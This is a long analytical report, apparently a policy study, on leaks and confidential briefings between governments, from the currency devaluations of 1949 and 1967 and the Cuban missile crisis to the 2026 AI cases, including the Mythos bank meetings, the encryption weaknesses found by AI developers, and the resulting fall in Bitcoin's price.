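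The Bank of England spent about $126 million supporting the pound before New York closed that Thursday, and $1,450 million on Friday. The total of $1,576 million overstates the loss, because the Bank received pounds in exchange. At $2.7825, the lowest rate at which the pound was supposed to trade, that money bought about £566 million, which was worth $1,359 million after the devaluation. By this rough calculation, Britain lost about $217 million to the people who had sold pounds.

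It isn't clear how much of this the foreign consultations caused. Foreign Office Historians' *What's the Context? 18 November 1967* (2017) notes that rumours of devaluation were already widespread in the British, European and US press, and very poor trade figures for October had just come out. Newton does not identify who told reporters about the loan talks, and it could have been someone in London, Washington or several other capitals. The formal notice to allies came too late to explain most of the selling, since Johnson heard of the final decision only on Friday afternoon, about a day before the announcement.

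The full list of people who knew is also uncertain. The State Department's *Circular Telegram From the Department of State to All Posts* (1967) went out four minutes before the announcement was due. It set out what US missions could say if foreign monetary authorities who already knew approached them, but it did not name any.

US officials had reason to protect British secrets because they wanted Britain to continue sharing them. In the mid-1960s Fowler's predecessor, Douglas Dillon, warned the White House that a leak from Washington of a confidential memorandum on British finances would "go far to destroy the spirit of confidence" with which the British Treasury dealt with his department, according to the State Department's *General and Financial and Monetary Policy*.

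### The closing of the gold window in 1971

Fowler had feared that a British devaluation would turn speculators against the dollar, and the devaluation did add to the pressure on it. Foreign governments could exchange dollars for US gold at $35 an ounce, but by 1971 they held far more dollars than the United States had gold to cover. President Richard Nixon settled on a plan with a small group of advisers over a weekend at Camp David. In a broadcast on Sunday 15 August 1971, he ended the exchange, known as the gold window, and announced a 10% surcharge on imports.

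Nixon did not consult allied governments before closing the gold window. The head of the IMF and Japan's prime minister heard shortly before the broadcast, too late to act. The secrecy was easier to justify than Britain's treatment of Europe in 1949, because a central bank that knew the window was about to close would have had a strong reason to demand gold first. A promise of confidentiality would not have removed that incentive, and an official who kept the promise would arguably have been failing their own country.

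No significant leak is known, but the surprise was costly for others. When Nixon spoke, it was already Monday morning in Tokyo and the markets were open. Japan bought roughly $4 billion over the next two weeks to hold the yen at its old rate, then let it rise. European governments closed their currency markets for a week. Much of Japan's loss came from its decision to keep trading, but even a day's warning would have given its officials time to consider closing the market.

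The diplomatic dispute lasted until December, when the main industrial countries agreed on new exchange rates in Washington and Nixon dropped the surcharge. The surcharge would have angered trading partners even with a week's notice, so it is hard to say how much of the damage came from the lack of warning. Japan had particular reason to be resentful, because a month before imposing the surcharge, Nixon had announced his visit to China with almost no warning to Tokyo.

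### Briefing allies about the missiles in Cuba

In October 1962 the United States told its main allies about Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba only shortly before announcing the discovery publicly. President John F. Kennedy learned of the sites on 16 October, after a U-2 spy plane had photographed them. He planned to reveal them and announce a naval blockade in a television address at 7 p.m. on Monday 22 October.

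The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, received a short message the night before the address, and the US ambassador brought him the photographs about 12 hours before it. Dean Acheson showed the photographs to President Charles de Gaulle in Paris about seven hours before the address. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer heard in Bonn later that day. Canada's prime minister, John Diefenbaker, had less than two hours' notice.

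De Gaulle asked whether Acheson had come to consult him or to inform him. Acheson admitted he had come to inform him, and de Gaulle supported Kennedy anyway. Diefenbaker publicly suggested that neutral countries inspect the sites, which implied doubt about the US evidence, and he delayed putting Canadian forces on higher alert for about two days. His relations with Kennedy were already bad, so the short notice was probably only part of the reason.

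The secret came closer to leaking in Washington than abroad. Kennedy had abandoned a campaign trip on Saturday, supposedly because of a cold, and officials were working through the weekend. By Sunday, before most of the foreign leaders had been told anything, reporters at the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* had pieced together much of the story. Kennedy asked the publishers to hold it, arguing that early publication would let Moscow act first. Both papers withheld the news about the missiles, though on Monday they reported that the capital was in crisis. This is an example of the inference route, and only the cooperation of a few editors prevented full exposure.

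US officials protected their sources more carefully than the photographs. Harrington (2022), in *Intelligence Disclosures in the Ukraine Crisis and Beyond*, points out that the Soviet Union already knew about the U-2, which probably made it easier to release the pictures. The United States and Britain did not reveal that they were also relying on Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer spying for them. Soviet authorities arrested Penkovsky on the day of the address and executed him the following May. They had been watching him for some time, so there is no good reason to blame the allied briefings for his arrest.

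Scott (2024) argues in *The Strategic Disclosure of Intelligence Requires Stronger Guardrails* that revealing the extent of US aerial surveillance prompted the Soviet side to raise its alert levels and shoot down a U-2 over Cuba. But Kennedy also announced a blockade in the speech that revealed the surveillance, and the blockade alone would very likely have put Soviet forces on alert.

### Sharing intelligence on Russia's plans for Ukraine

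In the devaluation cases governments shared their own plans, but in the autumn of 2021 the United States shared intelligence about Russia's plans to invade Ukraine. The best account of how it did so is Calabresi's *Inside the White House Program to Share America's Secrets* (2024), which draws on interviews with more than a dozen current and former officials.

Intelligence chiefs told President Joe Biden in mid-October 2021 that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. In early November the CIA director, William Burns, travelled to Moscow and confronted Vladimir Putin by telephone with a partly declassified version of the evidence. On the way home his team gave EU and NATO partners a more detailed presentation. The first big public disclosure, a *Washington Post* story on Russian troop movements, followed on 3 December. The invasion began on 24 February 2022.

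White House staff edited the secret details to hide how the United States had obtained them, then asked the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to clear the wording. Officials there agreed on the language with the agencies that had produced the secrets. As requests multiplied, the office developed a standard form that recorded who wanted the information, who would use it, where it came from and why it should be released. The White House learned to ask for individual facts or maps rather than whole reports, and it limited requests to judgements in which the agencies had high confidence.

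The biggest omission was the evidence. For the December story, officials found commercial satellite photographs that showed what US spy satellites had seen, and released those instead. Officials had no such substitute in February, when the State Department announced that Russia planned to stage and film a fake attack. When a reporter asked for proof, the spokesman could only repeat the allegation.

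Allied governments also had doubts, though they had seen more. A senior US intelligence official recalled French, German and other officials replying that Americans always overreacted and that Russia had too much to lose. Allies still remembered the false US intelligence on Iraqi weapons in 2003. One government's confidential account therefore doesn't always persuade another, and withholding evidence to protect a source makes persuasion harder. Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, said that officials began including details they couldn't make sense of themselves, which Scott cites as good practice for sharing intelligence with allies.

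Calabresi reports no case in which the United States lost a source because of the disclosures. Scott argues that the published maps taught adversaries nothing new about US capabilities. Harrington, writing a few days after the invasion, was more worried, with good reason, because the disclosures covered Russian intentions as well as troop movements, and outsiders can rarely learn intentions from photographs. An intelligence agency would seldom announce that it had lost an informant, and Russia could have changed its communications without anyone outside noticing. The public record therefore doesn't show whether the disclosures did no damage or did damage that remains secret.

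The benefits of the disclosures are uncertain too. They did not prevent the invasion. John Kirby, then the White House national security spokesman, said they delayed it by "at least a week", but he was defending his own administration's programme. The disclosures probably helped allies respond faster once the invasion began, because governments that had dismissed the warnings in November could by then see that the Americans were right.

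### Notice, numbers and content

| Case | Notice before publication | Foreign recipients | What they learned | Known leak or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 devaluation | 11 days for the US and Canada, about one day for Ireland | Six in the first meeting | The date, and later the rate | No known leak; anger in Europe |
| 1967 devaluation | A week's warning of a possible devaluation, about a day for the decision | Unknown, in several governments and the IMF | A request for loans, then the decision | Loan talks leaked; $1,576 million spent in two days |
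| 1971 gold decision | Almost none | Almost nobody | The decision | No known leak; a four-month dispute |
| 1962 missile briefings | From about a day to under two hours | Four leaders and close advisers | Photographs and a planned blockade | Story partly out in Washington; friction with Canada |
| 2021–22 Ukraine disclosures | About a month | EU and NATO partners | Judgements about a rival's plans | No confirmed loss of a source |

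Longer notice did not go with more leaks in these cases, but this does not show that long notice is safe, because governments gave the most time to the people they trusted most, or shared information they were willing to publish anyway. Cripps, for example, would probably not have given every finance ministry in Europe 11 days' notice. Comparing 1949 with 1967 suggests that a briefing is harder to keep secret when the government giving it asks for something, since the recipients then have to consult bankers, ministers and one another. A briefing on AI acceleration that includes a proposal for a joint pause would be harder to keep secret for the same reason.

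The type of content matters at least as much. Any trader could profit from knowing a devaluation date before it was published, so governments shared it late. The judgement that Russia would invade Ukraine lost little of its value when newspapers published it, and only its source needed lasting protection. A US briefing about AI acceleration at an American company would resemble the devaluation cases if it included dates, while a briefing about acceleration at a Chinese company would be more like the Ukraine disclosures. Neither kind of case covers technical secrets, such as how to build an atomic bomb, which a rival can use for years.

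Five cases are too few to estimate a leak rate, and they weren't chosen at random. Historians study them because they were dramatic and because governments later opened the files or officials talked. Hundreds of quieter briefings may have gone smoothly, or leaked without anyone finding out. Diplomatic archives are unlikely to reveal such leaks, since an official who tipped off a broker had no reason to write it down. Researchers found evidence in price records that the Cold War coup plans leaked, but these records are little help for 1949, when so many traders had already guessed the news.

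## Briefings about powerful AI models in 2026

Officials shared AI secrets in two well-documented cases in 2026, but neither was a briefing by one government to another about AI acceleration. In April, finance ministries and central banks tried to find out what Anthropic's Mythos model could do to banks' computer systems. Later that year, US officials kept secret some weaknesses that AI developers had found in encryption, but told at least one ally about them. Governments may have briefed one another about acceleration without the press hearing of it.

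The encryption case is the closer parallel. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises on protecting computer networks, learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. But a government told of AI acceleration may receive only a judgement and have no obvious fix, whereas one told of a weakness in encryption can replace the affected systems, and its own mathematicians can check the claim if they see the details.

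VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the developers told US officials they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. That forecast is the part of the encryption secret most like news of AI acceleration.

### How the Mythos meetings became public

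Anthropic first gave Mythos to a small group of companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so they could secure important systems before similar models became available. Anthropic said the model could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to, and that the company had discussed these abilities with US officials before the release. Anthropic's accidental leak in March had already revealed the model's name, so the main thing outsiders did not know was how worried governments were.

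On Tuesday 7 April, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of the largest US banks at the Treasury to warn them about Mythos and similar models. By Friday, Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) had published the date, place and purpose of the meeting, along with the names of five bank chiefs on the guest list and one who could not attend, citing unnamed people familiar with the private discussions. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, was asked about the meeting on television the same day and said Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release until officials "have figured everything out".

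| Event | Date | First known press report |
|---|---|---|
| US Treasury and Federal Reserve meet bank chiefs | 7 April | By 10 April |
| Bank of Canada meets major banks and financial firms | 10 April | 10 April |
| Bank of England plans to meet bank and insurance executives | Still to come on 10 April | Before the meeting |
| Policymakers discuss Mythos at the IMF and World Bank meetings | Mid-April | By 16 April |

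The Treasury meeting stayed secret for only three days. If 60 people knew about it, counting officials, bank chiefs and their aides, a leak rate of 0.1% per person per week would give only a 2.5% chance of a leak within three days under the basic model of leak risk. For a 50% chance, the rate would have to be about 2.7% per person per week.

That rate would be much too high for most secrets, because meetings that stayed quiet are missing from the record and the people at this one had little reason to hide it for long. The meeting was meant to get banks to protect themselves, and the bank chiefs could not do that without telling their security staff. By contrast, the six foreigners whom Stafford Cripps warned about the pound in 1949 had no need to tell anyone for several days. Many of the bank chiefs had another reason to be in Washington, a meeting of their trade group, but this did not keep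 the warning out of the press.

The leak probably did little damage, because Bloomberg's account contained no technical details that Anthropic had not already released. It did support Anthropic's claims about how powerful its product was, since Bessent and Powell, unlike Anthropic, had no obvious commercial motive when they summoned the country's main banks at short notice. A foreign analyst could learn from the guest list alone that US officials feared a risk to the whole financial system.

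The meeting also gave sensitive information to bank chiefs whose firms trade in financial markets. They knew before most investors how seriously US officials took the threat, which might have helped someone trading security companies' shares. Bloomberg did not report that any bank traded on this knowledge. Still, a government that warns banks about AI acceleration would be wise to treat the warning as material non-public information and record who received it.

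### Foreign officials who knew less

The Canadian and British central banks each met with firms in their own countries. These meetings brought more people into the discussion, but they are not evidence that the United States had confidentially briefed either central bank. News of the American meeting was already public, so officials elsewhere could have acted on press reports and Anthropic's own publications.

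On 16 April, Bloomberg's *Mythos AI Sparks Fear and Confusion Among Global Finance Elite* (2026) described the mood among policymakers in Washington for the spring meetings of the IMF and the World Bank. War in the Middle East and an energy shock dominated the talks, but Mythos added "a layer of dread", and people had far more questions than answers about it. Finance officials from outside the United States complained that they knew less than their American counterparts.

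Those complaints are a real example of the risk of leaving people out, though the officials could reveal only how little they knew. Trust between governments suffered, which could make officials less willing to cooperate in a later emergency.

Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, sought a briefing for the Financial Stability Board, which he chairs. This would have answered many of the complaints at once. But the Board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from more than 20 jurisdictions, including China, so anyone briefing all of its members would have to assume that Beijing would receive everything. Such a briefing could safely cover the size of the threat and the precautions banks should take, but not unpatched software flaws, even if members promised confidentiality.

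### Leaks about OpenAI and US safety rules

Leaks about powerful models also occurred without foreign recipients. In June, reports of an internal meeting revealed a request that OpenAI stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 model. In July, the press reported on a White House preview before it took place.

An internal meeting can reveal a secret to many people at once. If 200 employees hear it and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given week, the chance of a leak within a week is 18%, higher than for 60 foreign officials over two weeks. The figure of 200 is only an illustration, but the comparison suggests that a government worried about a leak from an ally should first ask how the developer plans to tell its own staff.

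The report of the July preview is more useful to traders because a preview suggests that a release may be near, and they can bet on the date. Once a newspaper has published the plan, everyone can trade on it, so the advantage belongs to people who knew before publication.

The US government also tried to keep some of its own safety measures confidential, but the press reported on them in August. VandeHei later reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them. He also reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, and compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". He was unsure why it was kept secret. A government might want to avoid revealing what a rejected model could do, but secrecy also spares officials from defending their decisions.

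The Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, took the opposite approach in June, when its agencies published a warning. Publication suits advice that thousands of organisations need to follow, and advice can't leak once it is public. Before then, only the people who draft or approve the warning can misuse it. Publication works poorly for a decision about one company's unreleased model, because few people need to act on it and the details could help a competitor.

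### The encryption secret

The encryption findings stayed secret much longer than the Mythos meeting did. VandeHei dates the private conversations between the Trump administration and the developers to the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation about their progress. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) later confirmed in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed.

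The *New York Times* reported on 3 December that the NSA had responded by asking OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography work and to confine any further research to a small team in close contact with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of the story, says the request came weeks earlier, before rumours about broken encryption began to circulate. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, and says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work and build on it.

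On 8 December, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the agency disputed the reports of a requested pause. Some of the disagreement may be about wording, since a pause in one line of research wouldn't necessarily slow AI as a whole. Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a request in their joint statement, but they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Including that argument would be odd if nobody had suggested slowing down, but it doesn't prove that the NSA made the request.

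If the secret held from the summer until late November, it lasted longer than the basic model would predict. If 100 people knew it for 20 weeks and each had a 0.1% chance of leaking it per week, the chance of no leak would be 14%. With 30 people, it would be 55%. The companies restricted access to the findings, so few people may have known, and cryptographers and NSA staff may leak much less often than politicians. A better estimate is impossible because the companies have not published exact dates for their discoveries.

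The secrecy may also have been less complete than it looked. By 30 November a rumour was circulating that an AI laboratory had broken RSA-2048, an encryption standard that banks and many others use to protect data online. Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI developer, wrote on X that he had "heard this from a few people". The Straits Times' *German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked* (2026) reported that Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, was reviewing the claim. Experts were sceptical, and no laboratory had confirmed the claim.

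### From rumour to official warning

Anthropic made the situation harder to follow by publishing papers on lattice cryptography the same day, 30 November. This is the mathematics behind some of the new encryption designed to resist quantum computers, which could one day break many current methods. The papers described a theoretical quantum attack on the new standards, whereas the rumour was about an older standard. Investors had to interpret both on the day Anthropic's share price jumped after the company announced a training delay.

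The day after the papers appeared, Rhein-Zeitung's *Gerüchte um geknackte Verschlüsselung entkräftet* (2026) reported that experts considered the published attack impractical because it would need a "galactic" amount of computing. On 2 December the NCSC concluded that the research did not threaten post-quantum (quantum-resistant) cryptography. It told organisations to keep to their existing timetables (Woollacott, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, 2026).

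The NSA and two other US bodies jointly announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but said that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Separately, the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption. A coalition of US technology companies also made a late-night appeal for urgent action, according to EUalive's *Big Tech sounds encryption alarm as AI fuels cryptosecurity fears*.

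In its separate notice, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile this notice with the calmer joint announcement. The two are compatible if the threat was serious for secrets that must be kept for years but not for anyone's bank account that week. Officials did not explain this at the time, and they named no affected algorithm that outsiders could check.

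They also did not explain whether the warning had anything to do with the papers Anthropic had published two days earlier. According to Faisal, the *Financial Times* reported that the warning had been prompted by private findings by OpenAI and Anthropic, not by the published papers. The companies confirmed on 5 December that the government had been referring to their own discoveries and that these were unrelated to the lattice papers. By then, several claims had been circulating together for a week.

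| Claim | What emerged by 8 December |
|---|---|
| An AI laboratory had broken RSA-2048 | No laboratory confirmed it; VandeHei reported that the developers had not broken encryption |
| Anthropic's papers threatened the new standards | The attack was theoretical, and the NCSC saw no threat from it |
| AI companies had found weaknesses in encryption now in use | The NSA, the NCSC and the companies all confirmed it |
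| The NSA had asked developers to pause research | Two news organisations reported it from their own sources; the NSA pushed back |

The rumour about RSA-2048 was therefore false or at least unsupported, but it was close to a real secret. Someone who knew about the discoveries could have told a friend, who then exaggerated them. People could equally have heard that Anthropic was about to publish something on encryption and guessed the rest. Musk's remark fits either explanation. An investigator couldn't tell from the rumour's content alone whether anyone leaked, and would have to trace it to its first source.

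Insiders talked more freely after the official warning. The *New York Times* reported the alleged pause request one day later, and VandeHei described months of private talks three days after that. Reporters had a better idea of what to ask once the agencies had confirmed a discovery, and some insiders may have felt that the main secret was already out. A government planning to confirm AI acceleration in general terms should expect almost immediate pressure to reveal the details.

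The US government and the developers tried to regain control with coordinated statements on 5 December. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes them as an effort to calm fears after a week of conflicting warnings. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had consulted officials closely on what to reveal and when. VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies expected, so there may have been an agreed publication plan that events then disrupted. If the joint statement had accompanied the first warning, it would have cleared up the confusion with the lattice papers three days earlier.

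### Which allies heard first

Britain had confidential information about the discovery by 3 December. That day Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. He added that it was "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's published research. He would not identify the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers, and he referred journalists to the NSA for questions about who had made the discovery.

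Whitehouse did not say when the Americans told the NCSC. It could have been months before the public warning or only hours. The agency's reassurance on 2 December doesn't settle the timing, because it concerned only the lattice papers and would have been correct whether or not the agency knew about the other discovery. There is therefore no firm evidence that Britain heard before the American public did, though it was clearly told more.

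The briefing was useful to both governments. Whitehouse could tell the British public, on his own agency's authority, that the threat was real but not immediate. The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office also agreed with the NSA's assessment. A second government's endorsement helps Washington because sceptics might otherwise suspect the NSA of exaggerating, or of having its own reasons to steer people towards particular kinds of encryption. The endorsement would be more convincing if the NCSC had checked the mathematics itself. Whitehouse's word "valid" suggests that it did, but does not establish it.

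Britain also revealed little through its actions, because the NCSC kept its existing timetable, under which organisations should move their highest-priority systems to post-quantum cryptography by the end of 2030. It used the US advisory to stress those dates, and Whitehouse insisted that they were not optional. A new deadline before the American announcement would have invited questions about what the agency knew. By contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI brought their moves forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. If suppliers or staff had noticed that change before the announcement, they could have inferred that something was wrong with the old encryption.

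Other European governments were in a weaker position. Zerkalo.az's *Европа опасается новых угроз кибербезопасности из-за недостатка информации из США* (2026), a Russian-language summary of reporting by *Politico*, describes officials trying to assess the risk and calm the public without enough reliable information. Governments consulted one another, and the European Commission held internal discussions. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer, asked whether Europeans would ever see the affected algorithms and predicted that they would get the most important information late. The summary compares the episode with Mythos in the spring, when Europe also had to interpret partial information from the United States.

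It is less clear whether Germany was briefed. On 30 November the BSI said it would give no further assessment until it had finished reviewing the RSA-2048 claim. It would probably have said this whether it knew nothing or had been briefed in confidence. Times of Suriname's *Europe calls to beef up cybersecurity against AI, quantum threats* reports that by 3 December the BSI had joined the US and British agencies in seeing no immediate threat. It could have based that view on a confidential briefing or only on the American announcement.

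No leak can be traced to Britain, but one briefed ally over an unknown period is very little evidence about whether briefing allies leads to leaks. The unnamed sources for the main stories could have been in Washington, at the companies or abroad. The political harm from selective briefing is clearer. By 7 December, Clark and Roussi (2026) were reporting, in *The US encryption push unnerves Europe's cybersecurity apparatus*, fears among European officials and researchers that US intelligence agencies would become the final judges of whether European systems were secure. Telling more governments earlier might have eased that fear, but any government that learned which mathematics was weak could also have tried to exploit the weakness.

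### How much of Bitcoin's fall the news explains

Bitcoin was an obvious target for anyone trading on the secret. Its owners authorise payments with digital signatures that rely on elliptic-curve mathematics, and a thief who could forge those signatures could take their coins. The companies did not say in their joint statement whether this kind of mathematics was affected. Standard Chartered halved its Bitcoin price forecast for 2027 to $100,000 and warned that the network could also be slow to respond, because it has no central authority to push through an upgrade.

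After the official warning, Bitcoin was down about 13% early on 3 December in New York and touched $50,926, its lowest price since August 2024. Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026) quotes James Butterfill of the investment firm CoinShares, who attributed the selling "in significant part" to fears about cryptographic security. Two days later the price dropped below $41,000, about half its level on 4 November, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026).

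The advisory can't fully explain why the price halved. A 13% fall to about $50,900 implies a starting price of roughly $58,500. If the price was about $82,000 on 4 November, it had already fallen 29% before the drop on 3 December. It then fell another 30% from that starting price by the morning of 5 December.

| Date | Approximate price | How the figure is known |
|---|---|---|
| 4 November | $82,000 | Implied by the later halving |
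| Just before the fall of 3 December | $58,500 | Implied by the 13% drop |
| 3 December, low | $50,926 | Reported |
| 5 December, early | Just under $41,000 | Reported |
| 7 December | $46,500 | Reported |

Bitcoin's fall in November therefore had some other cause, unless people who knew about the discoveries were already selling. Comparing the fall with Bitcoin's normal variation is one check for such selling. If the price usually moves by about 3% a day, it would usually move by about 16% over four weeks, so a 29% fall is a little under twice the normal variation. That is unusual but not extraordinary, and measuring from a day when the price happened to be high exaggerates the fall. *Bitcoin Has Collapsed Spectacularly as Fear Spreads of AI Cracking Its Cryptography* (Tangermann, 2026) also describes a currency that was already weak before the news.

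Forced selling probably deepened the December fall. Many traders borrow to make larger bets, and exchanges automatically close their positions when losses get too big, which pushes the price down further. These liquidations exceeded $2.2 billion across cryptocurrencies in the 24 hours to the morning of 3 December. Ether, XRP and Solana also fell sharply. They too depend on digital signatures, so their fall is consistent with a fear about encryption, but it is also consistent with general nervousness about cryptocurrencies. A better test would compare them with currencies that already use quantum-resistant signatures.

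The reassurance had a much smaller effect. According to The Rupture Brief, Bitcoin rose about 3% after the joint statement of 5 December, from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, but lost that gain by mid-afternoon. Investors may have noticed that the companies had confirmed the weaknesses while leaving open whether Bitcoin was affected. Two days later, according to Tangermann, the price was around $46,500, above Saturday's low but still far below its level before the warning.

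Someone who sold Bitcoin just before the fall of 3 December and bought it back at Saturday's low would have made about 30% before costs, compared with about 6% from betting against security companies after the Mythos leak in March. The people who might have traded on inside information included staff at several US agencies, the developers, the NCSC and perhaps the companies that prepared the late-night appeal. But anyone who believed the false rumour about RSA-2048 and sold on 30 November would have made almost the same profit. Trading records could identify the sellers without showing which of them had inside information, the same difficulty as with the pound in 1949.

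The timing also suggests that investors gave the official warning more weight than the rumour. Tangermann reports a 20% fall over the week to 7 December, which implies that the price was about $58,100 when the week began. The rumour was already widespread by then, and the price was still about $58,500 just before the big fall of 3 December. These figures are rounded, and the rumour may have lowered the price before that week. Even so, the rumour that AI had broken one of the world's main encryption standards seems to have had little effect on the price during those days. A 30% fall came just after a milder statement from the NSA.

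## What official confirmation is worth to foreign spies

A foreign intelligence service may treat official confirmation of AI acceleration very differently from a rumour, as Bitcoin investors seem to have done during the encryption scare. Confirmation can make a rival government more confident that there is something worth stealing. It may also reveal where to look, if it includes a company, a model or a date.

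### How much confirmation adds

Suppose a rival government is deciding whether to try to steal an unreleased model, and the theft pays only if AI acceleration is real. If it isn't, the rival's own developers will soon build something as good. The expected gain from trying is

*psV* − *C*

Here *p* is the rival's belief that the acceleration is real, *s* is the chance that the theft succeeds, *V* is the value of the model if the acceleration is real, and *C* is the cost of the attempt, including the risk of getting caught. If confirmation moves the rival's belief from 30% to 90%, *psV* triples. If the rival was already at 80%, a move to 90% raises *psV* by only one eighth. In the table, *sV* is 10 and *C* is 6, in arbitrary units.

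| Rival's belief | Expected gain before costs | Expected gain after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 | −3 |
| 80% | 8 | 2 |
| 90% | 9 | 3 |

A rival that put the odds at 30% would leave the model alone until confirmation made the theft worth attempting. A rival that put them at 80% would already be trying, so confirmation could only make it try harder. The increase from 80% to 90%, a gain of one eighth, can still matter near the break-even point. If the attempt cost 8.5 units instead of 6, a rival would hold back at 80% and go ahead at 90%.

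A persuasive statement also changes a listener's belief less when the listener is already nearly convinced. If officials are 21 times as likely to make the statement when the acceleration is real as when it isn't, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, implies that hearing it raises a listener's probability that the acceleration is real from 30% to 90%. A listener who starts at 80% would move to about 99%, which raises the expected gain before costs by 24%.

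Details that reveal where to look raise *s*, the thief's chance of success, instead. If knowing a model's name and the month it was completed doubles *s*, it also doubles *psV*, however confident the rival already is. For a rival that is 80% confident, those details add eight times as much to *psV* as an increase in confidence to 90% would.

The claim that official confirmation matters little once developers publish their own figures is about right for the bare fact of acceleration. A Chinese analyst who had read what Anthropic, OpenAI and METR published in autumn 2026 would probably have put the chance of acceleration well above 30% before any confirmation.

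Official confirmation is worth more to spies when the secret is more specific. A rival might be 95% sure that some acceleration is under way but only 30% sure that a particular company will fully automate its research within a year. Confirming the second could triple the expected gain from theft. The stolen model would also be more valuable if automated research were about to lengthen the time a rival needs to build an equivalent. IFP puts that time at about eight months, based on past trends. It estimated, for example, that Chinese organisations would be able to deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026.

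The rival doesn't have to attend the briefing to benefit, since it may already have penetrated one of the governments that do.

### What Soviet spies supplied before Hiroshima

The Soviet atomic programme is the best-documented case of a government that had good secret intelligence about a technology before it saw public proof of it. David Holloway, who wrote the history *Stalin and the Bomb*, stresses in the Nuclear Museum's 2018 *David Holloway’s Interview* that Soviet physicists started from a strong position. In 1941 two of them used a paper that the physicist Rudolf Peierls had published openly in Britain to calculate that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of uranium.

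Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that American journals had stopped publishing new work on nuclear physics and correctly inferred that the United States had a secret project. According to the Nuclear Museum, he sent Igor Kurchatov, a leading nuclear physicist, pages of calculations and a sketch of an experimental bomb. When Kurchatov didn't reply, Flyorov wrote to Joseph Stalin in April 1942. According to a review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books, the letter probably wouldn't have made a difference by itself. An AI developer that published its research index every few months and then stopped would give foreign analysts the same kind of clue.

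Moscow already had far better evidence than Flyorov's. In July 1941 the MAUD committee, a group of British physicists, concluded that a bomb was possible with about 25 pounds of enriched uranium and that Britain could build one within a few years. Britain shared the report with American scientists that summer. By October John Cairncross, a Soviet spy in London, had passed it to Moscow. The leak therefore came from within the British government and had nothing to do with briefing the Americans.

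Soviet leaders did nothing with the report at first. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and a bomb would take years to build. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police and much of Soviet intelligence, also distrusted his own spies. Cook writes in *Radioactive Leak* that Beria thought the reports were probably a ploy to lead the Soviet Union into a costly dead end. Stalin approved a small research project in September 1942, after separate information arrived about German work on a bomb.

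Kurchatov, who took charge of the project, was more impressed. When he saw the MAUD report late in 1942, he judged that very good physicists had written it and that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought. He could not tell most colleagues where his ideas came from, and many attributed them to his scientific intuition.

The most useful technical secrets reached the Soviet Union through an allied arrangement. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, went to the US weapons laboratory at Los Alamos in 1944 as a member of the British team. He gave the Soviet Union the implosion method, which uses ordinary explosives to squeeze plutonium until it detonates. He also warned that plutonium atoms split spontaneously often enough to spoil a simpler design, which Soviet scientists could not have found for themselves because they had no plutonium to test. The first Soviet bomb followed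 the American plutonium design.

Donald Maclean, a British diplomat in Washington who spied for Moscow, had a different kind of access. In 1947 he became a secretary of the Combined Policy Committee, through which the United States, Britain and Canada coordinated their atomic work. The post let him see information on allied policy and uranium supplies but not bomb designs. Historians know less about what he passed on than about what Fuchs passed on. A political briefing on AI acceleration would mostly give people access like Maclean's, and would give them access like Fuchs's only if it shared methods or brought foreign researchers inside a company.

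### Truman's remark and the Soviet crash programme

This intelligence had changed Soviet priorities very little by the spring of 1945. In May Beria and Kurchatov asked for another 400 people, including support staff, for Kurchatov's laboratory. Holloway estimates that the whole Soviet project had roughly 1,000 people or fewer in early 1945. Agents predicted an American test on 10 July with a yield of 5 kilotons. The test took place on 16 July, and the explosion was at least four times as powerful.

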